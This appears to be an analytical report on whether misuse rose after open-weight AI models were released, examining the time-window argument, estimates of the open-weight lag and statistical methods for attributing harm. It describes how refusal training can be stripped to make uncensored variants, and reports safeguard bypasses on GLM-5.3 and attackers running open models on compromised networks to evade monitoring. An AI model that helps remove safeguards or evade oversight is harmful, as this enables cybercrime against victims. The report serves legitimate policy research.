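# Did misuse rise after near-frontier AI models were released with open weights? The evidence and the time-window argument

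## The time-window argument and what it predicts

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone may download and alter. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. A closed model stays on its provider's computers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface, and the provider can log their requests and close their accounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and V4-Pro, and the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai are open-weight.

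For years the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, usually by some months, a delay known as the open-weight lag. According to the time-window argument, if a closed model can do something dangerous today, society has until open models catch up to prepare for it. Since 2022 developers have released a series of models with open weights at or near the frontier (the level of the most capable models of the day), so there is now a record to test the argument against. Each release has a date, and one can check whether hacking, fraud, abuse imagery or worse increased after it. The argument's prediction is less obvious than it seems, though, and depends on what an open release changes.

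### What a release changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: more people can get access, users can customise the model more deeply, they can run it on their own hardware, and the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor and moderate use. A developer can ask the sites that distribute the weights to stop, but existing copies keep working and users can pass them on. Meta faced this problem in 2023, when its first LLaMA model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). Licence terms do little to control use either. Meta's terms prohibit military use, yet TIME relayed a Reuters report in 2024 that Chinese institutions with links to the People's Liberation Army had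 built a military tool on an old Llama model.

Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. A provider can train a model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, monitor use and ban accounts. Only the refusal training remains in a released model, and anyone who has the weights can remove it with a modest amount of further training. The result is an uncensored variant, a copy that no longer declines harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse and adds that safeguards hardly impeded the institute's own tests of recent open models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards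 of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models, but the researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so the comparison deserves some caution.

Closed models can be misused too, because users find phrasings that get past the safeguards and thieves may steal the weights. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself. But a closed provider can still respond by repairing a safeguard, banning a user or withdrawing the model.

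Not all misuse of open-weight models exploits this difference. Many people run these models through a hosting company, which can see which models its customers use and could moderate that use. A criminal who writes scam emails with a hosted open model might have done as well with a closed one. Openness-dependent misuse is misuse that required downloadable weights, for example because the attacker had to remove the model's refusals or keep the work off other people's servers.

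### The four premises

The clearest statement of the argument comes from the policy analyst Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards. Toner doubts that this can last, because the approach suits a frontier target and misuse is a fixed-capability one. A frontier target concerns the best models at any given time. These need world-class computing clusters, so a government can hope to find the few firms that build them. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox, and the cost of reaching any such level keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at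 least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Misuse falls in the second category because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everybody with a large plot of soil.

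Her alternative is to use the delay. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Closed models reach a dangerous capability first.
2. Their makers, and governments, can see it coming.
3. Open-weight models match it only after a lag.
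4. Defences that people build in the meantime reduce the harm once the capability is open.

The claim that closed models come first is well supported, with one known exception. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and has always found a closed model in the lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, used a broader index of ability. It rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model for about seven weeks, from Llama's release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

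The buffer for a capability can begin early if people foresee the capability. Toner points to uplift trials, which measure how far a model helps people with the steps towards a biological weapon, and to a 2025 OpenAI safety document that described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In her view, the buffer for that capability had already begun. Sudden jumps are harder to foresee. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had observed. Developers also hold back some of their strongest models, as Epoch AI notes, so a company may know about a capability well before the hospitals and power companies that have to prepare for it.

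The argument depends on whether defenders use the window to prepare. Toner's examples of preparation include training operators of infrastructure, building frontier models into widely used security software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in broad-spectrum vaccines. She stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and that the list is a sketch. Anthropic has tried this approach in cybersecurity by initially restricting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start before attackers had comparable models.

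After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the fix, ship it and get it onto users' machines. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to the flaws. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. This experiment is not evidence of harm, but it shows how a published fix can help an attacker before it reaches users. A count of flaws found during the window therefore overstates how much safer users are when it closes.

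Let F be the time between the first clear forecast of a capability and its arrival in a closed model, L the open-weight lag, and D the time a defence takes from decision to working use. Together, the premises imply that the defence will be ready by the time open-weight models have the capability if D is no greater than F + L. With two months' warning and a six-month lag, a software update that takes five months arrives in time, but a vaccine programme that takes three years does not. Toner favours lengthening this buffer, within limits, both by forecasting capabilities earlier, which raises F, and by holding back open equivalents of new frontier models, which raises L.

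She acknowledges that the plan could fail in several ways. Progress might be so fast that several threats arrive together. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case L is zero for the new ability. Infrastructure operators might change too slowly. She also responds to the suggestion that defenders will always have the better model and can simply use it against attackers with the older one. She says this works to some extent in some cases and should be one part of the strategy.

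Epoch made an earlier, more modest version of the argument in its 2024 report, writing that the lag "provides a window for policymakers and AI labs to assess frontier capabilities" (quoted in TIME). Assessing a capability takes much less time than defending against it, so evidence that the lag is long enough for assessment doesn't show that it is long enough for defense.

### How long the lag is

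Epoch's broad estimates from 2025 and 2026 use its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch's latest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), uses a version of the index for hacking skills. AISI has also run its own cyber tests.

| Published | Source | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
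| 2024 | Epoch's report, in TIME | Benchmarks and training compute, notable models since 2018 | About 1 year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |

The estimates in the table don't form a reliable trend. Those from 2024 and October 2025 cover partly the same period, so much of the drop from a year to three months must come from the change in method. The earlier report emphasized the 16 months between the first version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. In the later one, Epoch AI averaged the delay over levels of the index, so a long delay at one level had little effect on the result. That average was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3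 months, and the May 2026 estimate of four months is well within that interval.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with a closed one when the difference in their scores is not statistically significant. When it instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag for May 2026 rose from four months to six. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The average gap was 8 index points, and Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lag is 8/14 of a year, or about seven months. The stricter definition seems better for dangerous capabilities, unless a slightly weaker model would serve an attacker just as well.

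The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A plausible reason, suggested by Epoch AI, is that makers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. Epoch AI's own figures may understate the true gap for this reason, and also because closed developers keep some strong models to themselves.

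Cyber results vary with the length of the task. On 70 short exercises, AISI found GLM-5.2 (June 2026) comparable to closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a closed model that was released seven months before it and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025, so the gap has narrowed by this one consistent measure. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared models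 at a single date and judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at cyber than the strongest closed American models, which is compatible with a short lag when the frontier moves fast.

The average lag between open-weight and frontier models can mislead about a particular danger. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues treat the two models as having the same kind of ability, building complete attacks autonomously. Barry's lag of 6–7 months would put GLM-5.3 level with frontier models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both assessments can be right, since a model may cross one dangerous threshold while its average score is still behind.

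A lag of roughly half a year is a reasonable estimate for cyber, give or take several months. AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, and the lag for biology may well differ. A second delay comes between the release of open weights and similar performance on ordinary hardware, because the largest open models need more computing power than most people own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an overview of its research, estimates that frontier performance takes a year or less to reach a consumer graphics card.

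### Marginal risk

Even a capable open model may add little harm if attackers could already do the same by other means. Marginal risk is the risk that an open release adds beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm exists without open models.
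3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, a study might show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not compare it with what a web search gives.

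The authors worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open ones. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and get around any built-in restriction.

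The low verdict on cyber risk dates from February 2024 and rested on the stated assumption that defenders would continue to have the better tools and would invest in using them. Models that build complete attacks on their own make that assumption less secure, and so do the lower prices of open-weight models. At advertised rates, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also got less far. The framework also has two acknowledged limits, which are that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

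During the lag before the open release, attackers may already be getting the capability from closed models, through false accounts or weak safeguards. Any harm they cause this way belongs in the baseline, so the open release accounts only for harm beyond that.

### What should happen after a capability opens

The argument predicts that during the lag, the harm in question should stay near its base rate, the frequency it had before any model had the capability, because closed providers keep most attackers out. After the open release, the harm should become more frequent where nobody prepared, with a smaller increase or none where people built defences in time. The increase should be mainly in openness-dependent misuse. Other things being equal, a shorter lag should lead to a larger increase, because fewer defences will be ready.

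If harm did not rise after the weights were released, the result is ambiguous. The argument predicts this outcome if defenders used the window well. But if they did nothing and harm still did not rise, that is evidence that the models were less dangerous than feared, and so that the window was less necessary. A steep rise during the lag, before the weights were released, would be harder to reconcile with the argument than a rise afterward, because it would mean that closed access had not held attackers back.

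Whether preparation appears to have worked also depends on which harm one counts. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain in which a capability is developed, spreads and is used, causing an initial harm and then a wider impact. Society can intervene at three points after the capability spreads. Avoidance makes misuse harder or more expensive to attempt, defence makes attempts fail, and remedy limits the damage from those that succeed. Better email filters are a form of defence, so they could reduce successful break-ins while phishing messages kept increasing. Counting attempts would then suggest that preparation had failed, even if losses had fallen.

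A small model shows how many different situations can lie behind the same record. Let N be the number of additional harmful incidents a month that an open release would produce if every interested attacker used it and nobody had prepared. Let a be the share of that use which has begun, d the share of incidents that defences prevent, and s the share of the remainder that reaches any public record. Then

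recorded rise = N × a × (1 − d) × s

Suppose that N is 200, that a quarter of the attackers have taken the model up, that defences stop 80% of what they try, and that one incident in ten becomes known. The recorded rise is 200 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one incident a month. A nearly harmless model with an N of 1, immediate uptake, no defences and perfect records gives exactly the same figure. These numbers are invented, but the ambiguity is real, and each of the four factors supplies its own explanation of a flat record:

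1. The capability was not dangerous. N was small, perhaps because older tools already did the job or because attackers lacked something other than skill.
2. Defences worked. The danger was real and d was high.
3. Adoption is slow. Attackers have yet to learn of the model, obtain the hardware or change methods that still pay, so a is low for now and the rise may come later.
4. The harm went unseen. Incidents happened, but victims did not report them, or investigators could not tell that an open-weight model had played a part.

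These possibilities call for quite different policies, from relaxing to preparing faster. Telling them apart requires evidence on each separate factor, which a count of incidents cannot provide.

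## What it takes to attribute harm to a release date

Suppose recorded attacks rise in the year after a developer publishes a model's weights. To attribute the rise to the release, researchers need to know how many attacks would have happened that year if the weights had stayed private. They can't observe this counterfactual number, so they have to estimate it from other data. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such baselines are often difficult to establish and that risk comparisons can mislead as a result.

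The answer also depends on what R1's release is compared with. If DeepSeek had never built R1, people who wanted a cheap reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) would have had to wait for another. If DeepSeek had offered R1 only through its own service, they would have had the same model but no private copies. Kapoor and colleagues accept more than one baseline for marginal risk, but only the comparison with a service-only R1 isolates the effect of releasing the weights. That comparison is also harder to make, because DeepSeek offered both the service and the weights.

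### Two designs

Statisticians call the event whose effect they want to measure the treatment, which here is the release of the weights. An interrupted time series takes its counterfactual from the past. The researcher extends the earlier trend beyond the release and measures how far the later counts depart from it:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Tₜ + β₂Dₜ + β₃Pₜ + εₜ

- Yₜ is the number of incidents in period t, usually a week or a month.
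- Tₜ is the number of periods since the series began.
- Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards.
- Pₜ is 0 before the release and then counts the periods since it.
- β₀ is the level at the start of the series.
- β₁ is the change per period before the release.
- β₂ is the sudden jump at the release.
- β₃ is the change in the trend after it.
- εₜ is the variation in period t that the other terms leave unexplained.

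The estimated effect k periods after the release is β₂ + β₃k. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) fitted this equation to weekly counts of reports on AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report internet addresses involved in malicious activity. The treatment was the release of ChatGPT, a closed model, on 30 November 2022, and the data ran from January 2022 to October 2023. The estimated jump was 1.12 million reports a week, with a 95% interval of 625,000 to 1.61 million. The trend line implies that about 4.6 million a week would have been normal at that point, so the jump was roughly 24%.

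They also found that after the release the trend fell by 16,670 reports a week, which they call trivial beside the jump. But this decline accumulates, and by the end of the data, 47 weeks after the release, the estimated effect has shrunk to about 340,000 reports a week. The change in trend was not statistically significant, so these data fit a lasting rise about as well as a temporary one.

Difference-in-differences takes its counterfactual from a comparison group, which the treatment should not affect:

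Yₘₜ = α + γGₘ + λDₜ + δ(Gₘ × Dₜ) + εₘₜ

- Yₘₜ is the number of incidents in group m in period t.
- Gₘ is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the comparison group.
- Dₜ is again 0 before the release and 1 afterwards.
- α is the comparison group's average before the release.
- γ is the gap between the groups before the release.
- λ is the change over time that both groups share.
- δ is the estimated effect of the release.
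- εₘₜ is the unexplained variation.

δ is the change in the treated group minus the change in the comparison group. This equals the effect of the release only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the release, but not whether they would have kept doing so without it.

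The choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose the treated harm rises from 40 to 60 incidents a month and the comparison harm from 100 to 130. In absolute numbers, δ is 20 − 30 = −10, so the release seems to have reduced misuse. In proportional terms, the treated harm grew by 50% and the comparison harm by 30%, so the release seems to have increased misuse by about 15% (1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15). Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. Proportions are usually more natural when one kind of crime is much more common than the other.

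### Choosing the groups

The treated group should be a harm that downloadable weights make easier, such as sexual images of a particular person made with a specially adapted image model. To isolate the effect of openness, the comparison group has to be a harm that criminals can already commit just as well with closed models. Politely worded scam emails might qualify, since closed models routinely write polite emails and their providers can't easily tell which ones are fraudulent. A comparison with a crime that needs no AI, such as copying bank cards with a device fixed to a cash machine, would measure the effect of all AI progress during those months, closed and open together.

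Researchers could also compare countries. An open release might give people their first chance to use a strong model in a country where closed providers sell no access, but it would add less elsewhere. Researchers could compare languages in the same way if a new open model handles one of them much better than earlier open models did.

All these comparisons are less reliable when the treatment also affects the comparison group. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and sorted them into six stages of fraud, from hacking tools to money laundering. The money-laundering community would be a poor comparison group, even though its members mentioned AI only five times in eight years. If a new model made card fraud easier, the fraudsters would have more money to launder, so laundering would rise too and the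 researcher would underestimate the model's effect. People also move between the communities. The 8.8% of users active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the content.

### What else changes around a release

Closed models often come out in the same months as open ones. For example, Moonshot AI released the open Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Anthropic released the closed Claude Opus 5 a few days later (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Use of both kinds of model was also growing fast. Taboga bases his estimates on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models and measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Weekly traffic there rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025, when R1 came out, to 58 trillion in July 2026. Traffic to closed models from the top four American developers grew nearly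 fortyfold over the same period, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion. Misuse could therefore have risen substantially after R1 even if no criminal had used an open model.

Cybercrime also grows for reasons unrelated to a model's release. The equation for an interrupted time series allows for steady growth, but not for growth that happens to speed up at about the time of the release. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages collected from Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to draw the recipient into replying. ChatGPT spread in those years, but so did phishing kits, cheap packages with everything a beginner needs to set up a fraudulent website. The researchers could not tell machine-written messages from human ones, so they could not determine how much language models had contributed to the rise.

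A release date only roughly marks when people gain access to a model. A leak can put the weights in circulation early, as happened with LLaMA. People may also use a model through a service before they can download it. Moonshot AI, for example, launched Kimi K3 when its weights were only scheduled for release. Compressed copies that run on cheaper machines tend to come later and widen access again.

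Public interest can also peak after the release date. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) places the peak of mainstream attention a week later, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store. Share prices also moved mainly between 24 and 27 January. A one-week delay hardly matters in monthly crime statistics, but a delay of months does, and models can keep gaining abilities for months after their weights are released.

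*s1* (2025) shows that a small amount of training data can improve an open-weight model after its release. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, selected for difficulty, diversity and quality. They also controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" when it would have stopped, which could lead it to check its answer and correct mistakes. The new model beat OpenAI's closed o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. On one set of contest problems, the longer reasoning alone raised its score from 50% to 57%.

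According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the same work, the result shows that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. If so, tests on release day can miss abilities that someone later brings out with little effort. The original experiment used worked reasoning from Google's closed Gemini. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the developers used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 for a revised version, s1.1. So the release of R1 also improved an older open model, which makes misuse of older open models a poor comparison group for misuse of R1. However, the experiment concerned mathematics, and 1,000 examples may not improve skill at hacking or biology as much.

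Criminals also take time to adopt new tools. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, dates the first advertisement for one to 12 April 2023, more than four months after ChatGPT's release. The number of such services on the marketplaces and forums it studied then rose from two to 12 over July and August. On Dread, AI first came up in the bank-attack community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the money-laundering community after 27 months. A study that covers only the first six months after a release will miss late adopters like these, but a longer window includes other releases. Kimi K3 came out 18 months after R1, so the late effects of R1 fall into the baseline for Kimi K3.

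Criminals may also replace an old tool with a new one without committing more crime. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that language models had written at least 51% of the spam in their sample by April 2025. Their lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly used AI to improve their emails, not to change their strategies. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports a similar pattern on underground forums, where people who could already program were using AI in place of copied code, error checkers and cheat sheets. Similarly, if a gang that loses its ChatGPT accounts moves to a downloaded Qwen model, misuse of open models rises but total misuse stays the same. To tell a switch from a rise, researchers have to count every incident of a given kind, whatever tool the attacker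 used. Ideally they would also measure losses, because better-written emails could defraud more people even if attackers sent no more of them.

Finally, the number of reports depends on how hard people look, and they are likely to look hardest when a model is in the news. On Dread, posts about AI in the communities that trade stolen card data drew a median of eight comments, against four for other posts. In the hacking community, where AI had become a routine subject, they drew no more than usual. Sundriyal and colleagues attribute the difference to novelty. If security firms and victims react similarly, a famous release will increase reports just when researchers expect crime to increase. A comparison group corrects for this only if its incidents attract the same extra attention.

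### Testing whether misuse depended on openness

To judge whether a single incident depended on open weights, we can ask which steps of the attack would have failed if the same model had been available only as a service, with ordinary logging, safeguards and bans. Attackers probably could not have stripped out the model's refusals, or used malware that carries its own model and runs it on the victim's computer without contacting any provider. If every step would still have worked, as with most scam emails, the misuse did not depend on open weights.

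The model's name and where it ran are not enough to show whether misuse depended on open weights. In a threat-intelligence report, "DeepSeek" may refer to the company's own app or to a copy on the attacker's hardware, on a rented general-purpose server or with a hosting firm. An uncensored variant depends on open weights even when a hosting firm runs it, because somebody needed the weights to remove the refusals. A criminal who runs an unmodified model on a laptop may not need open weights, if they only wanted to save on fees and a closed service would have done the same work.

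The brand names of criminal AI tools are even less informative. Kapoor and colleagues note that sellers on the dark web advertise AI hacking tools, but that it is unclear whether these use open models. Users of Dread mentioned WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar products 109 times, but the mentions don't identify the models those products run on. The largest category of search terms in the Dread study combines ChatGPT and Claude with Llama and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, so we can't tell from its 968 matches how much of the interest was in open models.

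Price complicates the test. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 at its release, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Taboga points out that open weights keep prices down, because anyone with rented chips can offer the same model. A fraud that is profitable only at the lower price might therefore depend on open weights even if the fraudster never downloads them. But closed models can also be the cheaper option. In July 2026, xAI's closed Grok 4.5 cost $6 per million output tokens, while the open-weight Kimi K3 cost $15. An investigator would have to check which closed alternatives were on sale at the time and whether their safeguards would have stopped the attacker.

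Hughes and colleagues found that most people on the underground forums who took up AI used mainstream, legitimate products rather than tools made for crime. They also found signs that safeguards were limiting harm. This suggests that misuse that depended on open weights was a small part of ordinary cybercrime when they gathered their data, although some mainstream products are open-weight. That share could grow, because effective safeguards on closed models give criminals a reason to move to open ones. The study also leaves out states and serious organised crime, which have more money to run large models privately.

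### How large a rise would show

Suppose that none of these problems arises, and that a database records an average of 20 incidents a month with no trend. A researcher compares the 12 months before a release with the 12 months after it. If the incidents happen independently of each other, the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which measures how far it tends to stray by chance, is then

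√(20/12 + 20/12) ≈ 1.83 incidents a month

Researchers usually ask for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of announcing a change when there is none. To meet that standard, the true rise has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). With a standard error of 1.83 incidents a month, that is 2.8 × 1.83, or 5.1 incidents a month, a rise of 26%.

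A researcher who doesn't know that the baseline is flat has to fit a trend on each side of the release, as in the equation for an interrupted time series. The estimated jump is then the gap between the ends of two fitted lines, where each line is least certain. Its standard error doubles to about 3.7, and so does the smallest jump that the researcher can expect to detect:

| Incidents a month before release | Detectable rise, flat baseline | Detectable jump, trend fitted on each side |
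|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1 (26%) | 10.3 (51%) |
| 200 | 16 (8%) | 33 (16%) |
| 2,000 | 51 (2.6%) | 103 (5.1%) |

Real incidents are usually less regular than this, because one gang may attack dozens of victims in a week. If the variance is twice the mean, every figure in the table grows by about 40%. Large datasets can also give imprecise estimates. The AbuseIPDB study covered 464 million reported addresses, but its weekly counts varied so much that the standard error of the jump was 249,000. At 80% power, it could detect only jumps of at least about 700,000 reports a week, or 15% of the normal level.

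The problem is worse if open models account for only a small share of incidents. Suppose they play a part in one of the 20 monthly incidents, or 5%. If the release doubles their misuse, the total rises from 20 to 21. The researcher has about an 8% chance of detecting this, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. Misuse of open models would have to grow about sixfold before the researcher was likely to detect it. To detect a doubling, the researcher would need about 520 recorded incidents a month with a flat baseline, or 2,100 with fitted trends.

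Sorting incidents by whether they involved open models helps much more than waiting for a larger database. If investigators could do this reliably, the researcher would compare 12 open-model incidents in the first year with 24 in the second, and the chance of detecting the doubling would rise from 8% to just under 50%. This works only if investigators sort incidents from before the release as carefully as those from after it.

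Testing more release dates raises the chance of a false alarm. If no release had any effect, six independent tests at the 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. When the normal number of incidents is close to zero, as with mass-casualty attacks, there is almost no data even for the Poisson comparison.

### Published studies around release dates

Most of the quantitative studies examine the release of ChatGPT. Luu and Samuel come closest to the first design. Besides AbuseIPDB, they studied Chainabuse, a website where people report cryptocurrency scams. Using data from January 2021 to October 2023, they estimated that reports rose by 722 a week at ChatGPT's release, about three quarters above the level implied by their trend line. When they adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and for the similarity between one week's count and the last, the estimated rise was still 700, but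 the 95% interval was wide, from 58 to 1,342.

They used no comparison series, although they mention that one would strengthen the design, and they warn against a confident causal reading. The timing is another reason for caution. According to *Malla*, the first advertisement for a malicious service based on a language model appeared in April 2023, so a large jump at the end of November 2022 seems too early. It may be a later rise that the equation fitted as a jump, or it may have a different cause. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for instance, had filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and its collapse could have prompted more people to report scams.

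On the forum Dread, mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. These figures compare what people wrote before and after the release, without a comparison group. Some increase was inevitable because the search terms included the names of products that did not exist before. "ChatGPT" alone accounted for 375 of the 1,102 matching posts and comments. Even after the increase, AI appeared in well under 1% of the forum's content.

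Other researchers have estimated how much harmful text machines write. The Columbia team ran three detection programs on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught, using emails from before ChatGPT to estimate how often the programs mistook human writing for a machine's. They estimated that language models wrote at least 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker typically poses as a colleague or supplier. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers seem to test different wordings to see which get past filters and attract more clicks. *Beyond speculation* (2025) applied similar methods to false claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and estimated that machines had written or altered at least 1.7% of the texts from 2023. These studies are good evidence that criminals and propagandists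 adopted language models. However, they measure shares of text, not the amount of crime, and detecting machine writing does not show that an open-weight model wrote it.

Two studies use the release dates of open-weight models, but they examine outcomes other than misuse. The Bluesky study follows public discussion of R1, and Taboga compares share prices after R1 and Kimi K3. Exact share prices are recorded every trading day, which should make a release's effect easier to isolate, but both periods overlapped with companies' earnings reports, and the second also overlapped with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not try to isolate the effect of either release and declines to treat the price falls even as upper bounds on it. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of an open-weight release on phishing, spam, malware or criminal forums, although a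 small one could easily have been missed.

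## What the sources of misuse data can see

Isolating the effect of an open release would require incidents sorted by the model each attacker used. The public evidence comes from four kinds of source, none of them designed for that purpose. AI companies report misuse by their own customers, security firms monitor criminal forums, researchers recover files that attackers left exposed, and incident databases collect press coverage. In each of these sources, the share of harmful incidents that reach a public record (s in the formula for the recorded rise) probably differs between open and closed models, and the difference can be large enough to reverse a comparison of the two.

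### Reports by AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat-intelligence reports on the misuse and attacks they have observed. Many cases begin with a customer account, where a classifier flags suspicious requests or an investigator recognises a known hacking group. Staff can then read what the user asked the model to do, which is detail that is hard to get any other way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) includes the cover story one group used to try to get Gemini to look for flaws in routers. Google also saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code.

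Someone who runs a downloaded model leaves nothing in a provider's logs. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covered operations the company had disrupted: a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. If the same undergraduates had used GLM-5.2 on rented chips, Anthropic would have had no account to close and probably no case to report.

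Google can see somewhat further because it owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations hire to investigate break-ins, and tracks hacking groups across the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 tracker therefore covers both Gemini and other companies' tools. In one of its cases, described in eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, suspected operators of the espionage group UNC6508 had installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems they had broken into. They used the victims' computing power and avoided some of the monitoring done by commercial AI services, so detection depended more on the victims' own security controls.

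Investigators who examine an attack afterwards often can't tell which model the attacker used. In May, Google described an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool through a flaw the tool's maker did not yet know about. Google had high confidence that AI had helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the script contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini, and it named no other. Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?* notes that the security firm Sysdig also couldn't identify the model behind JADEPUFFER, a database-extortion operation of July 2026 that Sysdig judged to be AI-driven. Such cases count as AI misuse, but they can't be classified as misuse of either open or closed models.

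Even when the evidence comes from a victim's device, a hosted model is easier to identify than a private copy, because malware that contacts a model over the internet has to specify where to send its requests. PROMPTSPY, a program that attacks Android phones, sends a description of the victim's screen to a Gemini model and acts on the reply.

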